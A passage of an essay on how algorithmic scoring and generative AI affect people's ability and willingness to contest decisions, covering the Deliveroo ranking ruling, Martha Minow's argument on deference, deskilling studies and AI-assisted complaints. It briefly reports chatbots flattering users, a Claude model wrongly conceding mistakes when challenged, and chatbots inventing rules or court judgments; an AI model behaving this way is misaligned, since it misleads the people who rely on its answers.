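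Three unions argued that the ranking discriminated against strikers, because striking usually involves not turning up. In December 2020 the court agreed, since the system treated a striker like a rider who didn't want to work. The company couldn't defend this as neutral, because it made exceptions for some reasons, such as a technical fault in the app. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000.

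The scoring rule hurt strikers' chances of getting good sessions the following week, even if Deliveroo didn't identify them or intend to punish them. A rider who understood the rule might therefore decide not to strike. Accurate data wouldn't have solved the problem, since the riders really had been absent. Deliveroo had already stopped using the booking system by the time of the ruling. IPS Journal argues that workers facing such rankings need protection while a review is under way, because workers who lose their ranking quickly lose income.

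### Minow's argument about deference and passivity

Even people who face no punishment or monitoring may stay silent because they have no objection to make. In *Reclaiming Freedom While Democracy Decays and AI Surges*, the Harvard law professor Martha Minow (2026) argues that heavy use of AI may leave people in this position. She compares it with autocracy, in which rulers win compliance through fear, propaganda and attacks on rival authorities such as courts, universities and the press, and many of their subjects become passive. Generative AI encourages compliance through speed, a confident tone, flattery and designs that keep people coming back.

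Minow thinks people who stop questioning become less able to do it because they get less practice. She doesn't think this is inevitable. She blames companies' business strategies more than the technology, accepts that changing the design can help, and notes that people once had similar fears about writing, bicycles and telephones.

Plenty of evidence shows that people defer to AI. In one experiment Minow cites, people screening new ideas were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation when they had its help, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. But people who defer may still have their own view. The warehouse supervisor who said "the AI says so" knew that the belt had jammed. Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they have lost the ability to judge.

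A 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues involved nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In 2026, Grace Liu and colleagues reported trials with about 1,200 people in which roughly ten minutes of AI help made participants do worse and give up more often once the help stopped.

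Experts may lose skills too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics measured how often doctors found at least one precancerous growth during colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28% of patients before the clinics introduced AI to help spot growths to 22% afterward. The clinics did not assign the AI at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

Other studies that Minow relies on are weaker. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays, but only 18 returned for the session in which people who had used AI wrote without it. Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike demanding thought use AI more. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers how much critical thinking they did. Those who trusted AI more reported less, while those with more confidence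 in their own skills reported more.

Together, the trials support the claim that some uses of AI weaken particular skills, at least for a while, but none tested whether people become less willing or able to contest a decision. A student who has got worse at algebra can still see that the teacher marked somebody else's paper. The loss matters more for a reviewer who has to judge an essay or a scan, because the skill that fades is the one the reviewer needs. Habits may also change back, since the French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study questioned a chatbot more after a short workshop.

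The comparison with autocracy is weaker still, because chatbots often give in to people who disagree with them, whereas an autocrat punishes them. Minow cites research in which Anthropic's Claude wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when users challenged it. That was an early model, and giving in so readily is a fault, but it hardly teaches users that objecting is useless. Workers are more likely to learn that from a productivity score, which doesn't change when they dispute it and which their employer can use as grounds to dismiss them.

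### AI as help with an objection

AI can also help people object when they otherwise would not. Writing a formal complaint is hard for someone with little education or limited English, and a chatbot can turn a rough account into a clear letter, suggest which rule applies and list the records to ask for. The landlords in the Delft interviews wanted someone with legal and technical knowledge on their side, and most workers and students have nobody like that.

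Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found some evidence that using AI can help complaints succeed. They studied complaints by American consumers about financial companies, and those probably written with AI won compensation or another remedy more often than the others. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, but in an experiment participants also responded more favourably to complaints that ChatGPT had edited.

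A chatbot can also harm an objection. It may invent a rule or a court judgment, which would discredit a student already accused of cheating. It may also encourage someone to pursue a hopeless case. Employers who receive many polished letters may start to ignore them. A chatbot can't take the conveyor belt into account until the worker mentions it, so the worker still has to notice that the score is wrong and be willing to say so.
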